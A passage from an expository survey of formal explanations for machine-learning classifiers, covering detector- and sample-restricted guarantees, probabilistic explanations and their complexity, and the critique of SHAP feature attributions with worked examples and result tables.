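Rules work for tabular data, but nobody could list the rules that make pixels look like a digit. An alternative is to train a detector, a separate model $\pi$ that returns 1 for realistic inputs and 0 for others. Replacing $C(x)$ with $\pi(x) = 1$ in the definition gives explanations that cover only the inputs the detector accepts.

*Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) gives the example of a decision tree that distinguishes images of 0 from images of 1. Some pixels may be sufficient to determine the tree's prediction as long as the rest of the image completes a 0 or a 1. If the solver can fill the rest with parts of other digits or of a cat, it may find a counterexample, but an out-of-distribution detector would reject such an image.

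Amir and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, explaining a classifier together with a detector is at least as hard as explaining the detector alone. This is because even if a trivial classifier assigns class 1 to only one input, any other realistic input with the same fixed features is a counterexample to an explanation of that input. To find one, the solver has to search for an input that the detector accepts as realistic.

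The table shows what happens when the detector is a neural network. The decision diagrams here generalise decision trees, and #P is the counting counterpart of NP.

| Task | Decision diagram alone | With detector | Linear classifier alone | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change that alters the class | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | polynomial | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
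| Count the changes that alter the class | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

These are worst-case results, but they remove the theoretical advantage of simple models. Decision trees keep this advantage if the detector is also a tree, because the two can be merged into one tree that is not too large. Linear classifiers cannot be merged with a linear detector in this way unless P = NP. However, a tree is unlikely to recognise realistic photographs, and Amir and colleagues expect good detectors to need more expressive models than the classifiers they accompany. Image-classification networks are already hard to verify, and a verifier would have to analyse the detector as well.

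The detector also makes mistakes. If it accepts a meaningless image, the explanation may be longer than necessary. Rejecting a real image is more serious, because the guarantee then does not cover an image that the classifier may well receive.

### Guarantees over a sample

If the guarantee covers only a sample of inputs whose classes are known, no solver is needed. The definition is the same, except that $x$ ranges over the sample instead of the feature space. The sample can be the training data, and Létoffé and colleagues note that the samples drawn by LIME, SHAP or Anchors would also work. Computing an explanation requires only the model's outputs, so this approach can explain models of any size, including those kept secret by their owners.

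*Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (2025), by Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, gives a fast algorithm. In their example, the instance is (1,1,1,1) with class 1, and the sample has seven inputs. Four of these have class 0:

| Input with class 0 | Features that differ from the instance |
|---|---|
| (0,0,0,0) | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| (0,0,1,0) | 1, 2, 4 |
| (0,0,1,1) | 1, 2 |
| (0,1,1,0) | 1, 4 |

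An explanation has to be a hitting set of these rows. The procedure is the deletion algorithm with a count in place of the solver. It tracks how many fixed features each row contains and drops a feature unless a count would fall to zero. It drops feature 1, keeps feature 2 because of the third row, drops feature 3, and keeps feature 4 because of the last row, which gives {2, 4}. Going through the features in reverse gives {1}.

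The running time is proportional to the number of features times the size of the sample. A sample of a million inputs with 100 features takes on the order of a hundred million simple steps. Cooper and Amgoud's earlier algorithm needed up to 100 times as many. Finding the smallest explanation remains NP-hard.

Explanations over a sample are faster to compute because they prove much less. The sample in the example has seven of the 16 possible inputs. When Marques-Silva and colleagues add the other nine, {1} is no longer an explanation, because (1,0,0,1) has class 0. They call abductive explanations over a sample optimistic because one new input can refute them. Contrastive explanations are more robust because each rests on an actual input with a different class. More data can make a contrastive explanation shorter but cannot refute it.

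For an applicant, a sample-based abductive explanation therefore means that no one in the bank's sample with the same values for the features in the explanation got a different decision. It does not show what the model will do with the next applicant. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) aims to extend such explanations beyond the sample with statistical guarantees.

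### Properties that cannot hold together

Explanations over a sample can also contradict each other. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, state ten properties that one might want from a method and work out which can hold together. Four of them are the following:

- *Feasibility:* an explanation contains only values of the instance it explains.
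- *Success:* every instance gets at least one explanation.
- *Irreducibility:* no value can be dropped without letting in a sample input of another class.
- *Coherence:* explanations of different classes never fit the same input.

Abductive explanations over the whole feature space are always coherent, because no input has two classes. Over a sample, Amgoud and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee all four properties. A sample of four objects is enough to show the conflict:

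| Colour | Shape | Class |
|---|---|---|
| red | square | A |
| blue | square | B |
| green | round | B |
| green | star | A |

The first object's only irreducible explanation is "red", because "square" also fits the second object. The third object's only irreducible explanation is "round", because "green" also fits the fourth. Both explanations would apply to a red, round object, so it would be guaranteed to belong to class A and also to class B.

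Amgoud and colleagues test the alternatives on a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features. Without coherence, a method can explain that an antelope is a mammal because it gives milk and a crow is a bird because it has feathers. Without irreducibility, a method can be limited to explanations that conflict with no other candidate. The antelope's explanation then needs 14 features, including that it has hair, has four legs and is not venomous.

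They also propose training a decision tree that agrees with the model on the entire sample and explaining the tree instead. These explanations are coherent and quick to compute. They can also be short, as in the zoo example, where the tree tests for milk first. But many trees agree with the model on the sample and differ elsewhere. The proof is only about the chosen tree, so a coherent explanation may not be true of the model.

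Giving up coherence seems the smallest loss in the zoo example. No animal both gives milk and has feathers, so the 14 features only prevent a conflict over an animal that does not exist. The conflict would matter if the explanations were "gives milk" and "lays eggs", because a platypus does both. Cooper and Amgoud's version of coherence considers only possible inputs, so it allows the first conflict but rules out the second. However, someone must supply the constraints that determine which inputs are possible.

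### Choosing a range

| The guarantee covers | What is proved | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| every combination of values | the class is the same for any input that fits the explanation | the model's details and a solver |
| inputs that satisfy the rules | the same, wherever the rules hold | also a list of true rules |
| inputs that a detector accepts | the same, wherever the detector accepts | also a detector that the solver can analyse |
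| a sample | no exception in the sample | only the model's answers |

A guarantee should cover every input if supposedly impossible ones can reach the model. This can happen when applicants mistype their age, sensors fail, or attackers choose inputs that no ordinary user would send. If an explanation assumes a rule about which inputs can occur, its guarantee does not cover inputs that break that rule.

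A bank could, however, enforce the rule. If its software sends every application that breaks the rule to a human, the model decides only cases that the guarantee covers. A detector that screens inputs before classification has the same effect. Enforcement is practical for a few rules that are certain, such as a limit on years of work experience for a given age. With 2,000 mined rules, many ordinary applicants could be sent to manual review.

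## Explanations too long to read: trading certainty for brevity

Excluding impossible inputs shortens explanations, but many are still too long to read easily. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) explained random forests trained on 17 small datasets. The abductive explanations averaged 12.3 of 21 features on the German credit data, 15.6 of 35 on soybean diseases and 21.5 of 34 on radar signals from the ionosphere. For images, an explanation can include hundreds of pixels. The first experiments on neural networks showed that the smallest explanations are only slightly shorter than minimal ones.

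Researchers who call such explanations too long usually cite "The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two", a 1956 article by the psychologist George Miller. Miller reviewed experiments in which people could reliably tell apart about seven stimuli, such as tones of different pitch, and others in which people could repeat about seven digits or words after hearing them once. Neither kind of experiment tested whether people understand a written list of reasons, which they can reread. Miller also stressed that people remember more when they group items into familiar units. Seven is therefore only a convention for the length of explanations, and researchers would need experiments with readers to find out what length is too long.

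### Guarantees that hold for most inputs

An explanation can be much shorter if its guarantee may fail for a small share of inputs. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, call a set of features $S$ *δ-relevant* if

$$P\big(\kappa(x) = \kappa(v) \mid x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big) \geq \delta.$$

This means that if the features in $S$ keep their values and the others take random ones, the class stays the same with probability at least δ. Wäldchen and colleagues make every combination of values equally likely, so the probability is the share of inputs with those values on $S$ that keep the class. An abductive explanation is the case δ = 1, with the added requirement that no feature in $S$ can be dropped.

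Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, give an example of a decision tree with three features. The first two range from 1 to 4, and the third is 1 or 2. The tree returns "plus" if exactly one of the first two features equals 1, and "minus" if both do. If neither does, it returns "plus" when the third feature is 2 and "minus" when the third feature is 1.

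The tree returns "plus" for the input (4,4,2), and one abductive explanation fixes the first and third features. Fixing only the third leaves 16 possible inputs, and the tree returns "minus" for one of them, (1,1,2). The prediction therefore stays "plus" for 15 of the 16, or 93.75%. A user who accepts 93% certainty gets an explanation with one feature instead of two.

### Counting inside a search

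A solver can refute an ordinary abductive explanation with one counterexample, but to refute a probabilistic one it has to know how many counterexamples there are. The class PP contains problems of this kind, where the task is to decide whether more than half of all possibilities meet some condition. NP contains problems where the task is to decide whether a solution exists, and a proposed solution is quick to check. NP^PP combines the two, so a program must search for a solution and solve a counting problem to check each candidate.

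Wäldchen and colleagues proved that deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most $k$ features exists is NP^PP-complete for any δ from 0.5 to just below 1. A model with 40 yes/no features has about 848 million possible sets of ten. Each set leaves 30 features free, so checking one by brute force means running the model on about a billion inputs. Some algorithms can skip much of this work for particular models, but the result makes it very unlikely that any algorithm can do so for all models. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019), which contains the same theorem, notes that researchers assume NP^PP to be significantly harder than NP or PP.

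The proof starts from a known NP^PP-complete problem: deciding whether the first $k$ variables of a logical formula can be set so that most settings of the remaining variables make the formula true. An explanation can only fix features at the values they already have, so Wäldchen and colleagues give each of the $k$ variables a twin. The original has the value 0 in the instance and the twin has the value 1, so choosing which of the two to fix amounts to choosing the variable's value.

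They then tried to make the problem easier by tolerating errors near the threshold. Suppose a program must accept sets that reach 95% and reject those below 90%, but may give either answer in between. It can then test a set on 879 random inputs with at most a one-in-three chance of error, and repeating the test lowers that chance. This removes the difficulty of counting, but the search remains hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest size, where $d$ is the number of features and α is any positive number, however small. Returning all the features already achieves a factor of $d$, so an efficient algorithm can guarantee little improvement on that in the worst case.

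Wäldchen and colleagues stress that this is a worst-case analysis. Solvers routinely handle NP-hard problems, such as those for tree ensembles, but they are much less suited to problems that require counting inside a search.

### Fixing a feature can weaken the guarantee

The deletion algorithm relies on monotonicity, but fixing another feature can lower the probability that the classifier returns the same class. For example, the classifier "$x_1$ or not $x_2$" returns class 1 for the input (1,1). If all four inputs are equally likely, the probability of class 1 is 3/4 when no feature is fixed, but 1/2 when $x_2$ is fixed to 1.

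| Fixed features | Inputs that remain | Share in class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | all four | 3/4 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | (0,1) and (1,1) | 1/2 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | (1,0) and (1,1) | 1 |
| both | (1,1) | 1 |

Fixing $x_2$ lowers the probability from 3/4 to 1/2, because it excludes two inputs that are both in class 1.

Now let the threshold be 70%. The empty set meets it, so the shortest explanation has no features at all. Suppose the deletion algorithm starts with both features fixed and tries to free $x_1$ first. The probability falls to 1/2, so the algorithm keeps $x_1$. It then frees $x_2$. It could now free $x_1$ as well, but it does not recheck features, so it returns $\{x_1\}$.

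Rerunning the algorithm until nothing changes solves the problem in this case and gives a *locally minimal* set, from which no single feature can be dropped. Izza and colleagues use this definition, but their pseudocode makes only one pass, so it can return a set that is not locally minimal.

Even a locally minimal set may contain a smaller set that meets the threshold. Suppose a machine reads two labels, each in one of ten colours, and reports an error if exactly one of them is red. Both labels are red, so it reports no error. With both colours fixed, the probability of no error is 1. With only one fixed, it is 0.1, because the other label must also be red. With neither fixed, it is 0.82. At a threshold of 80%, neither feature can be dropped alone, but both can be dropped together. A program may therefore have to check all of a set's subsets to be sure that none is a smaller explanation.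 In 2026, Marques-Silva still named this lack of monotonicity as a challenge for probabilistic explanations.

### Changing the definition

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets*, restored monotonicity by measuring errors as a share of the whole feature space instead of the inputs that match the explanation. Their condition is

$$P\big(\kappa(x) \neq \kappa(v) \text{ and } x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big) \leq \delta,$$

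where δ is now a small permitted error. Fixing another feature can only remove inputs from this count, so one pass of the deletion algorithm finds a minimal set. For decision trees it takes polynomial time.

The drawback is that an explanation can pass simply because few inputs match it. Fixing five yes/no features leaves 1/32 of the feature space, or about 3%. If the permitted error is 5%, any five such features therefore pass, even if the model gives a different class to nearly every input that matches them.

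The same confusion appears in the paper's example, where the explanation fixes two yes/no features and the error is 2.7% of the feature space. Izza and colleagues conclude that the prediction holds for more than 97% of the matching inputs. But only a quarter of all inputs match the explanation, so the errors can make up as much as 11% of the matching inputs.

In experiments on decision trees, permitting an error of 1% cut explanations of network intrusion data from an average of 11.4 features to 4.4, but the shorter explanations held for only 53.7% of the sampled inputs that matched them. On a thyroid dataset, explanations shrank from 3.9 features to 1.4 and held for 96.9% of matching samples. A user who knows only the permitted error cannot tell which of these outcomes to expect.

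### Trees and linear models

For decision trees, the original probability is easy to compute. Each path allows a number of values for each free feature, and multiplying these numbers gives the number of inputs that follow the path. No input follows two paths, so a program can add up the counts. In the three-feature example, the paths to "plus" contribute 3 + 3 + 9 = 15 inputs and the paths to "minus" contribute one.

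Finding the best set is still hard, as Izza and colleagues conjectured in 2021 and *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) confirmed. However, the problem drops from NP^PP to NP, so an SMT solver can be used on it. In the 2022 experiments, the solver took between 0.4 and 18 seconds on average to find the smallest probabilistic explanations. The table gives their average length and, in brackets, the share of matching inputs that kept the class.

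| Dataset (features) | Certain | At least 95% | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (12) | 6.8 | 6.2 (98.4%) | 5.6 (94.6%) |
| Chess endgames (36) | 4.8 | 3.9 (98.1%) | 3.2 (95.4%) |
| Letter recognition (16) | 8.2 | 8.0 (99.6%) | 7.7 (97.7%) |
| Soybean diseases (35) | 6.4 | 6.4 (99.8%) | 6.1 (98.1%) |
| Spam emails (57) | 7.4 | 3.7 (96.1%) | 2.4 (92.4%) |

Only the spam explanations became much shorter. The deletion algorithm took about a hundredth of a second and gave explanations of almost the same length. At least 96% of its results contained no smaller explanation, so cases like the two red labels seem rare in trained trees.

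*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) proves that for linear models with independent features, every locally minimal set is truly minimal. A linear model adds up a contribution from each feature, so a feature's value either supports the class or counts against it, whatever the other values are. Fixing a value that counts against the class can never raise the probability of that class. A locally minimal set contains no such feature, since dropping it would keep the guarantee. All its features support the class, so if dropping one breaks the guarantee, dropping more cannot restore it. The classifier "$x_1$ or not $x_2$" is linear, and at (1,1) the value of $x_2$ counts against class 1, which is why fixing it lowered the probability.

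Izza and colleagues also tested naive Bayes classifiers, asking for explanations of at most nine, seven or four features. The first two limits lie within Miller's range. With a threshold of 90% and a limit of four, explanations of the income data shrank from 6.8 features to 3.0, and 94% of them met the limit. On the chess data they shrank from 12.1 to 4.8, but only 64% met the limit.

### Sampling for forests and networks

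Random forests and neural networks offer no quick way to count. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva therefore estimate the probability. One method draws random values for the free features and runs the model on each resulting input. To get within ε of the true probability, with a chance of at most η of missing it, the number of samples has to be at least

$$N = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{2}{\eta}.$$

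An estimate within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 samples, regardless of the number of features. The deletion algorithm makes one estimate per feature, so it divides the permitted 5% chance of error among those estimates. With 34 features, each estimate then takes roughly twice as many samples.

The next table shows some of the results for random forests at a threshold of 95%.

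| Dataset (features) | Certain | Probabilistic | Precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere (34) | 21.5 | 2.9 | 96% | 6.6 |
| German credit (21) | 12.3 | 3.2 | 97% | 5.4 |
| Soybean diseases (35) | 15.6 | 8.9 | 97% | 4.1 |
| Reoffending, *recidivism* (15) | 7.9 | 5.8 | 97% | 1.8 |
| Parity (10) | 6.8 | 6.4 | 99% | 0.4 |

On the ionosphere data, 19 of the 21.5 features only excluded the last few percent of inputs. But on the parity data, no threshold above one half can shorten the explanation. The class depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even, so leaving any of the counted features free reduces the probability to one half.

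Sampling uses only the model's outputs, so it could also run on networks that no verifier can handle. But that would make it much like Anchors, which also samples inputs and aims for 95% precision by default. The formal method did better in experiments on decision trees, where the true probability is known. On the spam data with uniform sampling, Anchors' explanations averaged 28 features and 65% precision, and each took almost 14 minutes. The formal explanations averaged 3.7 features and 96% precision, and each took about two seconds.

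For neural networks, the team used an approximate model counter, a program that estimates how many solutions a logical formula has to within a chosen factor. They explained binarised networks, whose weights and hidden values are restricted to a few whole numbers, trained to tell two digits apart in black-and-white images. With a threshold of 99%, explanations shrank from between 19 and 30 pixels to between 9 and 13. The shorter explanations took 28 to 345 seconds on average, while the certain ones took about half a second. The time limit was reached in 11 of 100 runs for telling 0 from 8.

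### What a 95% guarantee rests on

The percentage depends on how likely each input is assumed to be. Consider "$x_1$ or not $x_2$" again, with neither feature fixed. If all inputs are equally likely, the model returns class 1 for 75% of them. If $x_1$ is 1 in only 10% of cases and $x_2$ is 1 in 90%, and the two are independent, the share drops to 19%. If each is independently 1 in 90% of cases, the share rises to 91%. The abductive explanation $\{x_1\}$ guarantees the class under all three assumptions.

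Most of these studies treat all combinations of values as equally likely, which makes counting easier but is seldom realistic. This is a serious weakness for images, because random black and white pixels look like static and real digits are a tiny share of all possible images. An explanation could therefore hold for 99% of matching images and still fail for every real digit of the other class.

A common reply is to use a better distribution. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) calculates its guarantees under a model of how the features are distributed, so that realistic inputs count for more. But that distribution usually comes from training data. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev warn that such data may misrepresent the inputs a deployed model receives, and that these inputs can change over time. They are criticizing tools like Anchors, but the problem applies equally to formal probabilistic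 explanations.

Defenders can also point out that an abductive explanation depends on which inputs count as possible. That choice is easier to check, however, because a person can more easily judge whether a combination of values can occur than how often it does.

Keeping both explanations is probably best. If the deletion algorithm starts from an abductive explanation, the probabilistic one is always a subset of it. A bank could show a customer three features that determine the decision in 97% of cases, and give an auditor the full list of twelve that determine it in every case. The auditor would need the full list to look for discrimination. At a threshold of 95%, the algorithm may drop gender even if gender changes the decision for 4% of the inputs that match the explanation, and the people affected could all be women.

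## The dispute over Shapley values as a measure of importance

An applicant who receives a list of six facts that together guarantee a refusal may still want to know which mattered most. Such a list is an abductive explanation, which does not rank its features. Feature attribution ranks features by giving each one a number, and SHAP is the most popular tool for this. Since 2023, Marques-Silva and his co-authors have argued that the Shapley values SHAP estimates are misleading even when computed exactly.

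### The game behind SHAP

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. A game consists of a set of players $N$ and a function $v$ that gives the worth of every group $S$ of players. Suppose the players join one at a time in random order. A player's Shapley value is the average amount by which the group's worth rises when that player joins:

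$$\mathrm{Sv}(i) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\ \big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the players in $S$ come before $i$. With three players, it is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each single player and 1/3 for the pair. Shapley proved that no other rule meets a short list of conditions. Two of these are that the values must add up to what the whole group gains, and that a player who never changes the worth of any group must get zero.

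In SHAP's game, the players are the features, and the worth of a set of features is the model's expected output when those features keep the instance's values and the others vary:

$$v_e(S) = \mathbf{E}\big[\kappa(x) \mid x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big].$$

The scores therefore add up to the difference between the output for this instance and the average output. The critics' examples treat all inputs as equally likely.

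### A tree in which the decisive feature scores zero

In his 2024 survey, Marques-Silva describes a small regression tree with three features. The first two can be 0 or 1, and the third can be 0, 1 or 2.

- If $x_1 = 1$, the output is 0.5.
- If $x_1 = 0$ and $x_3$ is 0 or 2, the output is 0.
- If $x_1 = 0$, $x_3 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the output is 4.5.
- If $x_1 = 0$, $x_3 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$, the output is 2.25.

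The instance is (1,1,2), with output 0.5. Fixing $x_1$ guarantees this output, and changing $x_1$ alone changes it to 0, so {1} is the only abductive explanation and the only contrastive one. Features 2 and 3 are irrelevant. (The survey counts outputs within 0.5 of the original as unchanged. That would include 0 and make feature 3 relevant, so the example needs a slightly smaller tolerance.)

The table shows how the SHAP score of feature 1 comes about.

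| Features already fixed | Average output before | After fixing $x_1$ | Change | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.8125 | 0.5 | −0.3125 | 1/3 | −0.104 |
| $x_2$ | 0.625 | 0.5 | −0.125 | 1/6 | −0.021 |
| $x_3$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | +0.25 | 1/6 | +0.042 |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | +0.25 | 1/3 | +0.083 |

The contributions add up to 0. Feature 2 lowers the average from 0.8125 to 0.625 if it comes first and has no effect in any other position, so its score is −0.1875/3 = −0.0625. Feature 3 lowers the average from 0.8125 to 0.25 if it comes first and from 0.625 to 0.25 if it comes directly after feature 2, so its score is −0.5625/3 − 0.375/6 = −0.25. SHAP therefore ranks the only feature that matters for this output last.

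The two large outputs, 4.5 and 2.25, cause this. They belong to inputs that differ from the instance in both $x_1$ and $x_3$, but they enter the average whenever neither of these features is fixed. Setting $x_1$ to 1 excludes both the large outputs, which lowers the average, and the zeros, which raises it. Here the two effects cancel. Setting $x_3$ to 2 excludes the large outputs but leaves zeros in the average, so the average only falls.

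Writing $a$ and $b$ for the two large outputs makes the dependence explicit. The three scores are

$$\mathrm{Sv}(1) = \frac14 - \frac{a+2b}{36}, \qquad \mathrm{Sv}(2) = \frac{b-a}{36}, \qquad \mathrm{Sv}(3) = -\frac{a+2b}{36}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0, feature 1 scores 0.25 and the others score 0, which agrees with relevance. If both are 18, feature 1 scores −1.25. The abductive explanation is {1} in every case, because it depends on whether the output changes, not on how much.

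These are exact scores, so the problem lies in the theory. The SHAP tool has a separate problem. It only estimates the scores from samples, because exact computation is intractable for most models. Marques-Silva (2026), in the talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, cites experiments that found little or no correlation between the tool's estimates and the exact scores. Better sampling would bring the estimates closer to the exact scores, but in the tree above that would move the decisive feature's score closer to 0.

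### How often it happens

The values in this tree look contrived, and its output jumps abruptly. Létoffé and colleagues address the abrupt jumps with a model of two real-valued features whose output changes at no more than a fixed rate. In this model too, the only relevant feature has a Shapley value of 0 and the irrelevant feature has a nonzero one.

To see how common such cases are, the critics went through all 65,536 functions that map four yes/no features to a yes/no class. Marques-Silva gives the results:

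| Problem | Functions in which it occurs for some input |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a score other than 0 | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score, ignoring signs, than a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature scores 0 | 11.90% |
| A relevant feature scores 0 while an irrelevant one does not | 3.96% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all | 1.90% |

These percentages count a function even if only one of its 16 inputs is affected. The most damaging error, ranking an irrelevant feature first, occurs in only 1,664 of the 1,048,576 combinations of function and input (0.16%).

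Trained or published models are better evidence. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) examined two published decision trees, one for diagnosing meningitis and one for judging whether a watermelon is ripe. An irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for 151 of the 768 possible patients (19.7%) and 82 of the 486 possible melons (16.9%). In decision diagrams built from five public datasets, the same happened for between 11.5% and 33.3% of the inputs they tested.

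### What the scores measure

One defence of SHAP scores is that they serve a different purpose from abductive explanations. An abductive explanation shows what guarantees the output, while SHAP scores divide the difference between the output and the average among the features. In the example tree, the output is 0.3125 below average, and $x_3 = 2$ helps explain this because it rules out the large outputs. A feature that shifts the average has some influence on the model, even if it could not have changed this particular output.

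For example, one patient in the meningitis tree is over five, lives in a rural area and has neither vomited nor developed petechiae (small spots caused by bleeding under the skin). The tree returns class 1. This prediction has two abductive explanations, age with area and age with the absence of vomiting. The absence of petechiae is irrelevant, but its score of −0.143 is about three times the size of the scores for area and vomiting, which are 0.045 each.

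Huang and Marques-Silva count this as an error. But another of their examples shows that petechiae alone are enough for class 1 in this tree. The absence of petechiae therefore removes one route to class 1 and makes that class less likely on average, which is why the score is negative. A doctor might well want to know that one finding counted against the decision. Relevance cannot show this, because a value that only counts against a decision never belongs to a minimal set that guarantees it.

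The same happens in the classifier "$x_1$ or not $x_2$" for the input (1,1). Feature 1 scores 3/8 and feature 2 scores −1/8, although feature 2 is irrelevant. Opposing evidence of this kind probably accounts for many of the functions in the first row of the table.

Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the objection that the two measures need not agree. They reply that an irrelevant feature should have no importance, because once the features of any abductive explanation are fixed, its value makes no difference to the class. They also argue from adversarial examples, proving that a minimal set of feature changes that alters the class never includes an irrelevant feature, and that every relevant feature belongs to some such set.

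The second argument makes relevance easier to picture but adds little independent support. A minimal set of alterations that changes the class is a contrastive explanation by definition, and contrastive explanations together contain exactly the relevant features. Someone who doubts that relevance is the right standard therefore has no reason to accept this argument.

The critics have a stronger case with relevant features that score 0. The zero in the example tree is the sum of effects that cancel, as a defender can point out, but a user who sees only the zero cannot tell whether the feature has canceling effects or none. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, who used this game for explanations before SHAP existed, wrote in 2010 that the properties of the Shapley value ensure that the scores reflect any effect a feature has. The tree is a counterexample if one reads each score separately, as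 most users do.

Another defence of SHAP appeals to its record. Létoffé and colleagues quote researchers who acknowledge its limitations but point to its extensive use, its "demonstrated effectiveness" and its contribution to discoveries published in leading journals. They reply that "rigor cannot be established by popularity" and call for a reassessment of the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. They are right about citation counts, but a discovery that later experiments confirmed stands whatever method first suggested it. Reassessment is most urgent where a study relied on SHAP scores alone to decide whether a feature affected an individual prediction.

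Which scores help people understand a model is also an empirical question, and researchers have audited several Shapley variants with human participants.

### A game based on explanations

The critics accept Shapley's formula and blame the function SHAP applies it to. Their first fix replaced the expected output with the probability that the output stays the same. In the example tree, this gives feature 1 a score of 0.5 and the others 0. But if a model has only the classes 0 and 1 and the instance is in class 1, the expected output is already that probability, so the scores do not change.

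The repair they now recommend makes the worth of a set depend on whether it is a weak abductive explanation:

$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ guarantees the output,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Since fixing more features never removes a guarantee, adding features one at a time raises the worth from 0 to 1 exactly once, unless the empty set already guarantees the output. A feature's score is the share of all orders in which that feature completes the guarantee. In the example tree, feature 1 always completes it, so the scores are 1, 0 and 0.

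Adding an irrelevant feature to a set can never be what makes the set guarantee the prediction, because the set would then contain an abductive explanation that includes the feature. Adding a relevant feature does so when the features added before it are exactly the rest of an abductive explanation that includes it. A feature therefore scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant, so none of the problems in the critics' table can occur.

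Unlike SHAP scores, the new scores also do not depend on how the classes are numbered. Marques-Silva shows a tree with classes 0, 1, 4 and 7, in which the only relevant feature has a SHAP score of 0. Renumbering classes 4 and 7 as 2 and 3 raises that feature's score to 0.278, although the tree still classifies the inputs in the same way. In practice, people usually apply SHAP to the predicted probability of a class, which avoids this problem.

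Political scientists have used games of this type since 1954, when Shapley and Martin Shubik measured the power of committee members by how often each one turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The admissions classifier of Shih and colleagues closely resembles a committee in which work experience (W) and grades (G) have two votes each, first-time status (F) and the exam (E) have one each, and a motion needs four votes to pass. The committee's minimal winning coalitions, {W, G}, {W, F, E} and {F, E, G}, are the three abductive explanations of the classifier's decision. The Shapley values are 1/3 each for work experience and grades, and 1/6 each for first-time status and the exam. These values give the applicant a ranking of the features that none of the three explanations could give alone.

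This ranking has drawbacks. The scores are never negative, so they can't show evidence against the decision. The game gives a value of zero to a set of features that keeps the class for 99% of inputs, the same as to a set that barely affects it. In the random forest for the ionosphere data, it would therefore give credit to the many features that only help to exclude the last few percent of inputs, where the class changes. The scores also depend on which inputs count as possible, because this determines which features are relevant.

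### Counting explanations instead

*Formal feature attribution* scores a feature by the share of abductive explanations that contain it, without using a cooperative game. The score is easy to explain to a user, but it ignores the length of the explanations. In the admissions example, all four features score 2/3 because each occurs in two of the three explanations, even though work experience appears in one of them with only one other feature and the exam always appears with two.

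The result can be much worse when there are many explanations. In the earlier example of a model that admits everyone who passes a 20-question test, the perfect candidate has 184,757 explanations. Each correct answer occurs in about half of them and the pass occurs in only one, so counting ranks the pass last although it is the only feature the model uses. The game based on explanations gives the pass 10/21, or about 48%, and each answer less than 3%.

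An exact count also requires listing all the explanations, which can take far longer than finding one. In 2024, Yu, Farr, Ignatiev and Stuckey therefore published an approximate version that a user can stop at any time. In *The Explanation Game* (2025), Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé object that such alternatives to the Shapley value can also produce unsatisfactory rankings.

### nuSHAP

Marques-Silva and colleagues present nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the scores of the new game. It draws a random order of the features, adds them one by one and records which feature completes the guarantee. It repeats this many times, and a feature's estimated score is the share of orders in which that feature completed the guarantee. With the settings they used, each estimate has at least a 98.5% probability of being within 0.0015 of the true value. An irrelevant feature gets exactly 0 however few orders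 the tool tries, because it never completes a guarantee.

If an instance's only abductive explanation is {1, 2} and the tool adds features in the order 3, 1, 4, 2, it finds that {3}, {3, 1} and {3, 1, 4} do not guarantee the prediction. Adding feature 2 guarantees it, so feature 2 gets the credit for this order. When feature 2 comes before feature 1, feature 1 gets the credit. Over many orders, each receives about half of the credit.

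A solver would be far too slow for so many tests on a large model, so nuSHAP uses sample-based explanations, which only have to hold for the inputs in a sample. Each test needs at most one pass through the sample per feature in the set.

In the comparison with SHAP, both tools used the same samples, which the researchers recorded while SHAP was running. They measured how well the two rankings agreed on the top five features, with most of the weight on the first three. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the lists share no features. The table shows average agreement and time per instance for seven of the 11 datasets.

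| Dataset (features) | Model | Agreement | SHAP: seconds | nuSHAP: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (4) | decision tree | 0.84 | under 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Multiplexer (6) | decision tree | 0.70 | under 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Income (14) | logistic regression | 0.37 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Spam emails (57) | nearest neighbours | 0.41 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Connect Four (42) | nearest neighbours | 0.21 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
| Insurance customers, *coil2000* (85) | boosted trees | 0.05 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
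| Digits (784) | convolutional network | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

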